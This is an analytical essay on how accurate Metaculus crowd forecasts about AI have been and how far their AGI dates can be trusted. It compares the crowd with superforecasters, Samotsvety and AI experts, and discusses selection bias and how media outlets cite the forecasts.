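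Even when a question with a deadline resolves unambiguously, a forecaster's score on it doesn't show when they expected the event to happen. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved as No, and Epoch AI put the best result at the end of 2025 at about 41%. By September 2026, according to Todd, the best result was 94%. Someone who gave the question 5% because they expected AI to reach 85% during 2026 got the same excellent forecasting score as someone who gave it 5% because they expected that in 2040.

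### The scores on yes-or-no questions

The earliest result comes from the tournament that Metaculus held with the AI Index in 2018 and 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reported the tournament's Brier score when many of the 100 questions were still open. Dillon's 2021 analysis used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life.

In March 2023 Vasco Grilo, who writes on the EA Forum, used Metaculus's track-record page to compare its scores on AI questions with its scores on other subjects. Metaculus replied in May with a larger sample, drawn from four categories of AI questions instead of Grilo's one. The sample had 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people. Both analyses averaged each question's score over the whole time it was open.

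| Sample | Resolved questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index tournament | Some of 100 | 0.146 |
| Dillon, Community Prediction | 41 | 0.203 |
| Grilo, Community Prediction | 46 | 0.237 |
| Metaculus, Community Prediction | 64 | 0.207 |
| Metaculus, Metaculus Prediction | 64 | 0.182 |
| All subjects in March 2023, Community Prediction | About 1,700 | 0.126 |

Lower Brier scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The AI Index score is much better than the later ones, possibly because the questions that resolved soonest were the easiest. In all the later samples, the crowd did clearly worse on AI questions than on Metaculus questions as a whole.

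### Was the crowd "near chance"?

Grilo concluded that the Community Prediction performed almost randomly on AI, because its Brier score of 0.237 was close to 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% on every question. Metaculus objected that the sample was small and disputed that its own figure of 0.207 was close to random.

How good a score of 0.207 is depends on how predictable the events were. If an event has a chance p of happening and a forecaster gives exactly p, the expected Brier score is

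p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

A perfect forecaster, who gives every event its true probability, would average 0.25 on events with an even chance, 0.21 on events with a 30% chance and 0.05 on events with a 5% chance. That forecaster would score slightly worse than the Metaculus crowd did if all the events had a 30% chance. But a terrible forecaster who gave 45% to events with a 5% chance would also average about 0.21. The score alone can't distinguish good forecasts of hard questions from poor forecasts of easy ones.

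Metaculus tried to separate skill from luck with a simulation. It assumed that the crowd's average probabilities were exactly right and drew random outcomes for the 64 questions many times. In nearly a quarter of the runs, the crowd scored worse than 0.207, its actual score, so a well-calibrated crowd could easily get that result. Metaculus cautioned that this doesn't prove the crowd was well calibrated, since 64 questions are too few to tell. Pure guesswork is a much worse explanation, because someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33 and would almost never get down to 0.207 over 64 questions.

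The crowd therefore knew something, but a forecaster can do better than always answering 50% just by noticing that most of the events Metaculus asks about don't happen. About 36% of the 899 questions in the all-subject sample described earlier resolved as Yes. Eleven of Dillon's 41 AI events happened, so someone who gave every one of them a 36% chance would have scored 0.205, almost exactly the crowd's score. A similar rule scored 0.232 in Grilo's sample, slightly better than the crowd. If events in Metaculus's larger sample happened about as often as in Grilo's, the Community Prediction beat the rule in that larger sample by roughly a tenth and the Metaculus Prediction beat it by about a fifth.

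On yes-or-no questions about AI, the Community Prediction was better than guessing, but it added little to the knowledge that most things people ask about don't happen. "Near chance" is a fair description only in that second sense. The Metaculus Prediction did better, but the AGI dates that people quote don't come from it.

### Numbers, dates and a harder opponent

Forecasts did better on questions about quantities and dates. Metaculus scored 88 of these questions, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 people. It used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), rescaled to be roughly comparable with Brier scores. The Community Prediction scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, compared with 0.172 for a flat curve that spreads probability evenly over the question's range. The Community Prediction improved on the flat curve by 44%, compared with a 17% improvement over always saying 50%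 on the yes-or-no questions. When Metaculus reshuffled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the Community Prediction did as badly as the flat curve less than once in a thousand tries.

This result is the more relevant one for AGI forecasts, which are also about dates. But a flat curve is easy to beat. On the general AI question, a curve spread evenly from 2020 to 2199 would have a median of about 2110, a date hardly anyone who follows AI would defend.

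Lehmann's exchange-rate study, described earlier, compared the Metaculus Prediction with a stronger benchmark, though not on AI questions. On 13 questions about falling currencies, the Metaculus Prediction easily beat a constant 50%, but its average error was 72% higher than that of a random-walk model. Only the Russian rouble fell past its threshold. The crowd had given too much probability to dramatic falls and had responded more slowly than the model when rates moved.

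But currencies are unusually hard for a crowd to forecast, and Lehmann mentions other research in which crowds beat statistical models. In a study of the mpox outbreak, for example, the models did better only for forecasts one week ahead. AI has no standard model like the random walk, but someone could test the crowd's forecasts against a trend line drawn through past benchmark scores. Neither Metaculus nor its critics did this, so nobody knows how much the crowd's judgment adds to a simple trend line.

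### Too fast or too slow?

An average score doesn't show the direction of forecasters' errors, which matters more to someone who wants to adjust an AGI date. Dillon's 41 yes-or-no questions gave slight evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of the events would happen, and 11 did. If the crowd was right and the events were independent, there was only a 2.5% chance of a result that low. But AI events aren't independent, because one slow year can delay many of them, so Dillon considered the evidence weak.

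On 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than the crowd expected on eight and slower on eight. The crowd was also overconfident. The middle half of its forecast should have contained the answer on about eight of the questions, but did so on two. Both were about how many papers researchers would publish on some topic, which is easy to extrapolate. Other answers depended on things that few forecasters had thought about. For example, Bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics chips, and some benchmark scores hardly moved because nobody had tried to improve them.

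Open Philanthropy's Forecasting AI Progress tournament provided better material, with prize money and a wide range of AI topics. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, using the Metaculus Prediction at the moment each question closed. Across all 69 there was no lean in either direction, but this hid opposite errors:

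- AI systems improved faster on benchmarks than the forecasts implied.
- Computing power and the number of new papers grew more slowly.
- Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, also came in a little low, though this could have been chance.

These results could mean that AI was advancing faster than forecasters expected while its effects on the world lagged behind. Prieto was wary of this interpretation. The computing questions were partly about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The benchmark result therefore has the clearest bearing on AI progress, and in a later discussion Prieto gave an 80% probability that Metaculus had really underestimated it.

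The Metaculus crowd compared well with other forecasters in an experiment run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while the forecasters on Hypermind were furthest off. The crowd may therefore have expected progress on benchmarks to be too slow and still have done better than most of the alternatives.

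The accuracy of the forecasts in Prieto's sample was disappointing given the prizes. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numerical and date questions. A flat curve scores zero, and about 70% of the forecasts beat it. The average was 1.766 in the smaller AI series that top forecasters and AI safety experts had answered in 2019 and 2020, although only 11 numerical questions had resolved.

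A Metaculus employee replied that even a perfect forecaster can't always beat a flat curve. With two dice, for example, only the totals from 5 to 9 are more likely than they would be if all eleven possible totals were equally likely. A perfect forecast therefore beats the flat one only when one of those totals comes up, which happens two-thirds of the time. By that standard, 70% isn't bad. He also thought the comparison with the rest of the site was unfair, because many of the tournament's questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is rare on Metaculus.

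Neither point explains the pattern of the worst misses. When the crowd expected too much progress, the true value fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. The forecasts were too narrow as well as too high, as Dillon had also found.

### Questions resolved since 2023

All these analyses predate most of the recent progress in AI, and nobody seems to have published a similar study of Metaculus's AI questions since. Across all subjects, the crowd has remained accurate. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) compared an AI system with the crowd and found that the crowd's forecasts on Metaculus questions had a Brier score of 0.104 and were on the right side of 50% for 87% of the questions.

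One result for AI comes from qumeric's *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), a question about a programming contest for school students. It opened in September 2022 and resolved as 3 February 2025, when the crowd's median forecast was 28 November 2025. The crowd was about ten months late, although it could have followed the event closely for more than two years. This fits the underestimates that Prieto found on benchmarks. But only 41 people had forecast, and date questions that have already resolved tend to be those where AI succeeded earlier than expected.

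A simpler weakness appeared on a similar question, where the Community Prediction gave a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in August 2025 its median was 15 August 2026. In November of that year or later, with the question still open, the median was 28 August 2026 and the lower quartile was 15 July 2025. Some forecasters may have thought that a winner existed and Metaculus hadn't recognised it yet, but most had probably just not updated. Removing that 25% and scaling up the rest, which requires no knowledge of AI, would have improved the forecast and moved its median to about the middle of 2027.

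### The medians that passed

The best-known misses so far are forecasts of when weakly general AI would arrive. In March 2023 the median Metaculus forecast was about the middle of 2025. A few months later, The Decoder reported the median as January 2026, and the median was 18 October 2025 when a user opened Manifold's market on "weak AGI". All three dates have passed, and the Metaculus question is still open.

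A well-calibrated crowd should see half of its median dates pass without the event, so a single miss counts only a little against it. Suppose that in 2023 a sceptic gave weakly general AI a 20% chance of arriving by January 2026, while the crowd gave it 50%. The sceptic put 80% on what happened, which was nothing, and the crowd put 50% on it. The result therefore favours the sceptic by 80 to 50, a factor of 1.6. A reader who had found the two equally believable should now be about 62% confident that the sceptic was right. In general the factor is

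(1 − r) / (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the crowd gave to arrival by some date and r is the chance that the sceptic gave. At the median, p is 50%, so the factor can't exceed two, even for a sceptic who had called arrival impossible.

The three median dates that passed aren't independent misses. If nobody had announced a successful system by January 2026, then nobody had announced one by mid-2025 or October 2025 either, so all three forecasts missed for the same reason. Missing ten medians in this way on unrelated questions would be much stronger evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated crowd would do so only about once in a thousand times.

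Later dates will be a stronger test of the crowd's forecasts. Around New Year 2025, the crowd gave weakly general AI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2029. If that date also passes without it, the evidence could favour a sceptic over the crowd by a factor of up to four.

If the question resolves in September 2027, the mid-2026 median, then the earlier forecast that it would resolve in January 2026 will have been about 20 months too early, and the October 2021 median of 2047 about 20 years too late. Critics who cite the passed medians as proof of hype would then have to explain why the crowd made a much bigger mistake in the opposite direction before the excitement began.

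It is even less clear what the miss shows about forecasters' view of AI, because few developers have any reason to attempt the remaining conditions, such as the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the limit on exam papers in the training data. Someone who predicted the abilities of 2025 perfectly but assumed that a company would attempt the game would have got the date wrong. That would still be a mistake in forecasting the written criteria, since forecasters could read them in 2023.

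The median forecast may still prove correct, since a committee could decide that a model from 2025 was good enough. That looks unlikely, given the condition on training data, but it is a reason not to count the forecast as wrong while the question is still open.

### From short questions to AGI dates

People who trust the AGI dates often appeal to the site's record on other questions. Metaculus forecasters have been accurate about events that have already happened or failed to happen, so their date for AGI deserves to be taken seriously. The argument needs four things to be true:

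- The crowd is accurate on short-term questions in general.
- It is also accurate on AI.
- Its accuracy lasts when the answer is years away.
- Accuracy on short-term questions is a sign of good judgment about AGI.

The claim that Metaculus forecasts are accurate in general is well supported. A Brier score of 0.104 or 0.126 over many questions is far better than any constant forecast would get. Lehmann's result limits the claim to subjects without a good statistical model, but AI is probably one of them.

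The scores are markedly worse on AI questions, and the errors depend on what the question asks about. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most, which would help explain the worse scores but would not make the forecasts more reliable. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", where techniques that succeed elsewhere seem to fail. Many skilled forecasters outside Metaculus have also underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by more than other participants did, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

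Metaculus's 152 AI questions covered a mixture of subjects, including laws, export bans, company funding and the popularity of research fields. These subjects matter because someone who is wrong about the supply of chips will probably be wrong about AGI too. But Metaculus acknowledges that being right about them may not be enough to be right about AGI, and that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

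**Distance.** Grilo looked up how the Community Prediction had scored at different times before the answer came. The number of questions is in brackets.

| Time before resolution | All subjects | AI |
|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| One month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| Six months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| One year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| Three years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
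| Five years | 0.278 (8) | None |

A year or more before questions resolved, the crowd's AI forecasts were no better than always saying 50%. The rows cover different questions, because only a long-running question can have a forecast from three years earlier, and 13 questions is a very small sample. On the same 13, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107, so good forecasts were possible that far ahead for someone who knew which forecasters to trust. Prieto found that forecasts about two years ahead were no worse than those less than a year ahead, which is mildly encouraging. But as of mid-2026, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI is more than four years away, and in 2023 Metaculus had only eight resolved questions, on any subject, with forecasts made five years ahead. It must have more by now, though few can be about AI.

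Small errors can also go unnoticed in short-range forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is advancing 20% faster than it really is. An event they expect in one year will come about ten weeks late, which is hard to tell from bad luck, but an event they expect in ten years will come two years late. This assumes that the error stays at 20% and that there are no surprises, such as a chip shortage or AI speeding up its own development.

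The inference from short-term accuracy to good judgment about AGI is the weakest step. If it held, people with the right AGI date should do better on questions about next year. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in AI Digest's survey of 421 people, who forecast AI progress for 2025 and also gave dates for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who expected such machines after 2030 scored very slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily have been chance.

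People can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about what high scores lead to. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, while Lifland's median was around 2031. Much of their disagreement is about whether benchmarks measure progress towards AGI at all. Erdil could forecast every benchmark correctly and still keep his later date, so readers couldn't use even a perfect record on benchmark questions to decide which of them to believe.

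The Metaculus record therefore gives a reader some reason to prefer the crowd's AGI date to one from a person who has never been scored, but almost no reason to prefer an AGI date of 2030 to one of 2045. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* acknowledges that nobody can be calibrated on AGI directly, and recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones between six months and two years away. More such questions would show more clearly how accurate the crowd is on AI, but they would help with the AGI date only if people like Lifland and Erdil answered them differently.

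## Who the forecasters are and whom they represent

Readers can't yet tell from the track record whether to expect AGI around 2030 or 2045, so many people judge the Metaculus forecast by who made it. Supporters and critics both treat the 1,900 people on the general AI question as a sample of some larger group, but supporters usually take that group to be skilled forecasters, while critics take it to be AI enthusiasts.

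### Representative of whom?

A crowd represents a larger group if it gives roughly the answer the whole group would give. That group could be the public, AI experts, skilled forecasters, or everyone who follows AI closely.

Metaculus forecasters are not a representative sample of Americans, so their forecasts don't measure what the country expects from AI. A representative sample would probably forecast less accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares educated members of the public with the superforecasters and experts in its 2022 tournament. On short-term questions, the typical member of the public did about as well as a participant who beat only 3% of the others.

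A sample of AI experts would show what the field believes, but it might not make the forecasts more accurate, because it is doubtful that people who build AI are good at forecasting it. According to 80,000 Hours, published AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027, but it was doing so by 2024 at the latest.

Metaculus doesn't require its users to be skilled forecasters, although some are, and people usually cite its users' skill as the reason to trust it. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI systems have nearly caught up with the Community Prediction but still trail Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, so the open crowd's forecasts can't stand in for those of the site's best forecasters.

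The Metaculus crowd probably comes closest to representing informed opinion, meaning the views of people who follow AI closely, whether or not they work in the field. Nobody has a list of such people, so nobody can draw a proper sample of them to check how well the Metaculus crowd represents them.

A crowd can forecast accurately without representing any wider population. Structural engineers don't represent the public, but they will estimate how much weight a bridge can hold better than a representative sample would. The forecasters need to know the subject, and their errors need to differ enough to cancel out. The crowd's make-up matters because people from the same circles are more likely to share an error.

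### What is known about the crowd

Metaculus' *FAQ* describes the community as "often inspired by altruistic causes" but gives no breakdown by age, sex, country or occupation.

There seems to be no published survey of the people who forecast on Metaculus's AGI questions. In 2023 Christian Williams, who works at Metaculus, announced its first user survey in nearly three years, open to anyone who had made or read predictions on the site. The summary Metaculus posted with the results was about features, such as multiple-choice questions and questions that resolve sooner.

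A claim about what "the Metaculus community" thinks can rest on 1,900 people or on 14, because the number of forecasters varies between questions. In 2026 Metaculus showed 755 forecasters on a question about the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, 98 on a question about who will develop the first AGI, and 14 on a question about the death rate from infectious disease five years after AGI.

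Most people who forecast on AI questions answer only a few of them. Across the 64 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus analysed in 2023, people made an average of about five forecasts each. That average includes revisions, and a few heavy users probably raised it.

The AGI forecasters are also a small minority of Metaculus account holders. In early 2025, the Bridgewater contest had more than 17,000 registrations, while Metaculus listed 1,499 forecasters on the general AI question. The site doesn't seem to publish how many of its accounts are active.

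Even a good survey of all 1,900 forecasters could mislead, because the newest tenth of the forecasts can have about 90% of the weight. Unless the survey weighted people the same way, it would mostly describe forecasters who hardly affect the date.

Surveys of neighbouring communities give some indirect evidence about who forecasts on Metaculus. *2022 Survey Results* describes 186 people who answered a survey on LessWrong. Their median age was 28, 89% were male, about half lived in the United States, and 59% worked or studied in computing, including 18% in AI. Nearly half had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey, so the audiences of the two sites overlap a lot. But the LessWrong survey had no question about forecasting on Metaculus, and the 186 volunteers may not be typical even of LessWrong users.

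The survey asked when the "singularity" would occur, roughly the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction. Excluding impossible answers, the median was 2043, and the middle half of answers ranged from 2035 to 2060. In October 2022, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. The two medians are for different events, but they are close, which could be because the two groups shared members or read the same arguments.

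AI Digest's survey is an example of how AI forecasters can be described. The organisers recruited respondents through the social network X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

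Half of those respondents expected such machines by 2030. At about the same time, in February 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was April 2030. In a 2023 survey, published AI researchers gave 2047 for a similar definition. The Metaculus date looks closer to that of an AI newsletter's readers than to that of researchers, although the researchers answered more than a year before and many would probably give an earlier date now.

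### Do they count as experts?

80,000 Hours lists five kinds of experts on AGI and puts Metaculus under "expert forecasters". An introductory article on AI safety also cited Metaculus to support its claim that experts think human-level AI will probably arrive within the reader's lifetime. A reader objected that Metaculus accepts predictions from anybody and so doesn't collect expert predictions.

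The writers agreed that it would be wrong to call Metaculus forecasts expert predictions, and promised to make this clearer. They still wanted to keep Metaculus on the list because they thought its record compared well with those of many AI experts and superforecasters, and they suggested explaining this in a footnote. The critic replied that a footnote wasn't enough, because someone who had never heard of Metaculus would see it in a list of experts and assume it was a group of experts.

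The critic is right about the wording. Readers can learn almost nothing from Metaculus about what AI experts believe, since nobody knows how many of its forecasters are experts. The writers' defence is about accuracy, and a crowd without credentials can be accurate. But the record that supports this defence is strongest on subjects other than AI, and it measures the combined forecast, so it doesn't show that each of the 1,900 people is an expert forecaster.

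### Superforecasters and specialists in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) offers the best comparison between Metaculus and groups with stricter entry requirements. From June to October, 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease, and threats to humanity in general.

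Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, revised them over four stages, and wrote explanations, with prizes for good ones. The institute used reciprocal scoring for distant events. As a result, each participant probably put in more effort than a forecaster does on a Metaculus question about AGI.

Hadshar gives the results for the arrival of "advanced AI". A system would count as advanced AI if it passed four tests. The ranges in the table run from the median of the forecasters' 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles.

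| Group | People | Median date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All XPT experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| XPT AI specialists | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |
| Metaculus, general AI question | Not recorded | 2040 | Not recorded |

The XPT question that the superforecasters answered had much the same tests as Metaculus's general AI question, except that *Montezuma's Revenge* replaced the model Ferrari. 80,000 Hours is therefore not quite right to say that the superforecasters used the same definition as Metaculus.

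The difference can't explain why the superforecasters' date was later. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus crowd expected a system that could explore the Atari game and pass three easier tests by 2028. It expected one that could pass the other three XPT tests and build the Ferrari by 2040. A consistent crowd would therefore have expected the XPT's system by about 2040 at the latest. One XPT team reasoned similarly, saying that Metaculus forecasters would presumably give an earlier date for the XPT question than for Metaculus's own.

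The small samples are another reason for caution. About 30 AI specialists answered the XPT's questions on AI risk, but only nine gave a date for advanced AI. The median of nine dates is the fifth in order, so replacing one or two participants could have moved it by years. Among the superforecasters, too, fewer than half gave a date, so the tournament had its own selection effect.

The superforecasters' dates also moved closer together during the tournament. The standard deviation of their median dates fell by 38%, while that of the AI specialists' dates rose by 35%. Discussion may have corrected some superforecasters' mistakes or drawn the group towards a shared opinion. Either way, they didn't supply more than 30 independent judgments.

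They were also not independent of Metaculus. The team that compared the two questions knew that the Metaculus median was 2043 at the time. It wrote that the crowd had a solid record and might deserve some deference, but was probably underestimating how hard it would be for one system to do several different tasks. Another team cited Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* as evidence that Metaculus was too optimistic about technology, though Dillon himself considered that evidence weak.

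Some superforecasters chose late dates partly because of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. One team pointed out that probably nobody was trying to build a system with exactly these four abilities. They might only appear together as a by-product of a far better system, and showing that it could win the game might not be anyone's priority.

Their doubts extended beyond Atari. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour completely, or an equally profound change. This is a stricter definition than the four tests, but 13% is still very low given that their colleagues had forecast advanced AI for 2060.

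Their answers also depended on how the question was asked. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, while 38% agreed with the statement that it would arise within the next 50 years. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and some people may have answered quickly. Still, the superforecasters, who were chosen for their careful use of probabilities, didn't have one settled view of when AGI would arrive.

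### Skilled forecasters who follow AI

The XPT superforecasters differed from the Metaculus crowd in two ways: they had proved their forecasting skill, and they probably knew less about AI. The forecasting team Samotsvety helps separate the effects of skill and AI knowledge, because its members have excellent forecasting records and have also studied AI.

On 21 January 2023, eight Samotsvety forecasters predicted when AGI would arrive. Each chose the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, and *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* reports an average of 2041. Six chose years between 2034 and 2039, and the other two chose 2050 and 2060. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, with individual forecasts from 20% to 40%.

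Samotsvety adapted its definition from a Metaculus question about a demanding Turing test. The AI had to compete against someone who had better general knowledge than 95% of people and could consult experts. It would pass if at least half the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the human participants. Forecasters were told to follow the spirit of this definition and ignore awkward edge cases.

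Samotsvety's date was close to Metaculus's and 19 years earlier than the XPT superforecasters', so forecasting skill alone doesn't lead people to late dates. Much of the gap must have other causes. Interest in AI is an obvious candidate, and the different definitions and the release of ChatGPT between the two exercises may also have contributed.

The Metaculus median for general AI was falling from 2040 to about 2033 that winter, so it was probably a few years earlier than Samotsvety's forecast of 2041 when the team met. Metaculus forecasters may have been unusually excited about AI, but Samotsvety, a small team of skilled people who had studied the subject, was only slightly more cautious.

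Samotsvety warned that members who found AI important or interesting might have been more likely to take part. 80,000 Hours likewise describes Samotsvety as more strongly selected for interest in AI than the XPT superforecasters. Samotsvety also noted that its track record came mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year.

By January, the team put the chance of AGI by late 2042 above 50%, up from 32% a few months earlier. Members attributed the change to spending more time thinking about the subject and to using the latest AI systems. The membership was very similar both times, so new members can't explain much of the increase, but the people who stayed could have persuaded one another of something false.

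### Does interest in AI make the date too early?

The selection argument is older than Metaculus's AGI questions. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* observed that researchers who worked on AGI predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers, as one would expect if people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts concluded that collections of AI predictions were probably decades too early.

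Applied to Metaculus, the argument says that people drawn to AI are more likely to answer the AGI question and that they expect earlier dates, so the median is too early. A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose half of all well-informed people are enthusiasts who give AGI a probability e of arriving by 2035, and the other half are sceptics who give it s. If enthusiasts are r times as likely to forecast, the crowd's average is

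(r × e + s) / (r + 1)

If enthusiasts give an event a 70% chance and skeptics give it 20%, a crowd with equal numbers of each would average 45%. If enthusiasts are three times as likely as skeptics to forecast, the average rises to 57.5%. This selection moves the forecast 12.5 percentage points away from informed opinion, but possibly closer to the truth. Calling the forecast too early requires separate evidence that the enthusiasts are wrong.

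Interest in a subject can bring bias or knowledge, and the XPT has examples of both. On climate technology, the specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 for the superforecasters, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

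In AI, the specialists were again more optimistic, but this time they did better. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

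Each of the four results favours the specialists by a factor of between two and four. If the results were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65. But all four reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so together they are probably not much stronger evidence than the strongest single result. Neither group gave any of the outcomes as much as a 50% chance.

The superforecasters' forecasts about computing power have also failed. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with estimates by Epoch AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of computing in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. One team had argued that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, and some forecasters thought that companies might soon "come to their senses" and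 spend less.

The experts' median was $60 million. Even that was probably too low, because spending would have reached $80 million in 2024 at 34% a year, the slowest growth in Epoch AI's range. The superforecasters' range for annual growth through 2050 was 6% to 11%, and the experts' was 6% to 20%. Both are below Epoch AI's range of 34% to 91%, but that range came from recent trends, which may not last until 2050.

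These assumptions can move an AGI date by decades. Epoch AI modelled when AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, based on spending, hardware and better algorithms. The median was 2036 with Epoch AI's own figures. When Hadshar replaced the figures for spending and algorithms, the median became 2065 with the superforecasters' figures and 2052 with the experts'. The superforecasters didn't use this model for their own dates, but the comparison shows how someone who underestimates investment in AI could arrive at a much later date.

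Other evidence suggests the same. The AI Digest respondents were extremely bullish, yet they expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Prieto found no sign of bias in either direction on the 34 questions that had resolved in the Metaculus series that top forecasters and AI safety experts answered in 2019 and 2020.

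Enthusiasts have also made the kind of mistake that critics expect. The AI Digest respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who think about AI all day may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. On the 38 XPT questions that had resolved, taking all subjects together, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

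The evidence so far doesn't justify adding ten years to Metaculus's median date for AGI to correct for forecasters' enthusiasm about AI. On AI capabilities and investment, people less interested in AI have usually made larger errors, by predicting too little progress. But the enthusiasts could be right about test scores and revenue and still be wrong about how much work remains before AGI, which no resolved question measures.

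### How to tell bias from knowledge

Metaculus could use its existing records to compare forecasters who answer questions on many subjects with those who answer only questions about AI. If both groups gave the same AGI date, a special interest in AI would be less likely to explain the median. A short survey on occupation, AI experience and community membership, linked to each person's forecast, would allow finer comparisons.

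Those comparisons would still include only people who chose to answer the AGI question. To measure how many years this self-selection shifts the median forecast, Metaculus could pick 200 active forecasters at random, pay them to give an AGI date, and compare their median with the volunteers'.

Testing whether the gap reflects bias would require scoring both groups' forecasts on questions where they disagree, which could cover AI progress over the next year or two. If the volunteers expected faster progress and were more accurate, their interest had probably made them better informed. If they overestimated progress, their interest had probably biased them.

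Finding such questions is hard. Hadshar reports that in the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The 22 participants searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. A similar exercise on AGI dates could bring together Metaculus forecasters who expect AGI by 2030 and superforecasters who expect it after 2060.

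The XPT has one question of this kind that will resolve in 2030. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI specialists who answered gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

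## How Metaculus numbers are cited

Many people who have never visited Metaculus know one of its dates for AGI from an article that may not have explained who the forecasters were or what question they were answering. Journalists, researchers and campaigners have all quoted these forecasts, some much more carefully than others.

### Who cites them

In 2023 The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported the medians on both AGI questions under a headline about "human-like AI by 2026". Other news coverage cites single percentages. The site Improve the News lists forecasts on current events as "claims" on a page called *Metaculus*, including a 40% chance that OpenAI will file to go public by 2026. The entry doesn't show when the site took the figure, though the odds can change within days.

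Explanatory sites tend to give more context. Roser (2023), in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, reported that in November 2022 the Metaculus crowd gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The article came from Our World in Data, which explains global problems with charts, and the World Economic Forum republished it. Roser told readers that the Metaculus forecasters weren't AI experts and directed them to the question page for the exact definition. But the headline mentioned only experts, and the main chart combined 315 Metaculus forecasts with the views of 812 AI experts and a study by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, a web page for newcomers, gives Metaculus medians of 2033 for general AI and 2027 for weakly general AI, and dates both to July 2025.

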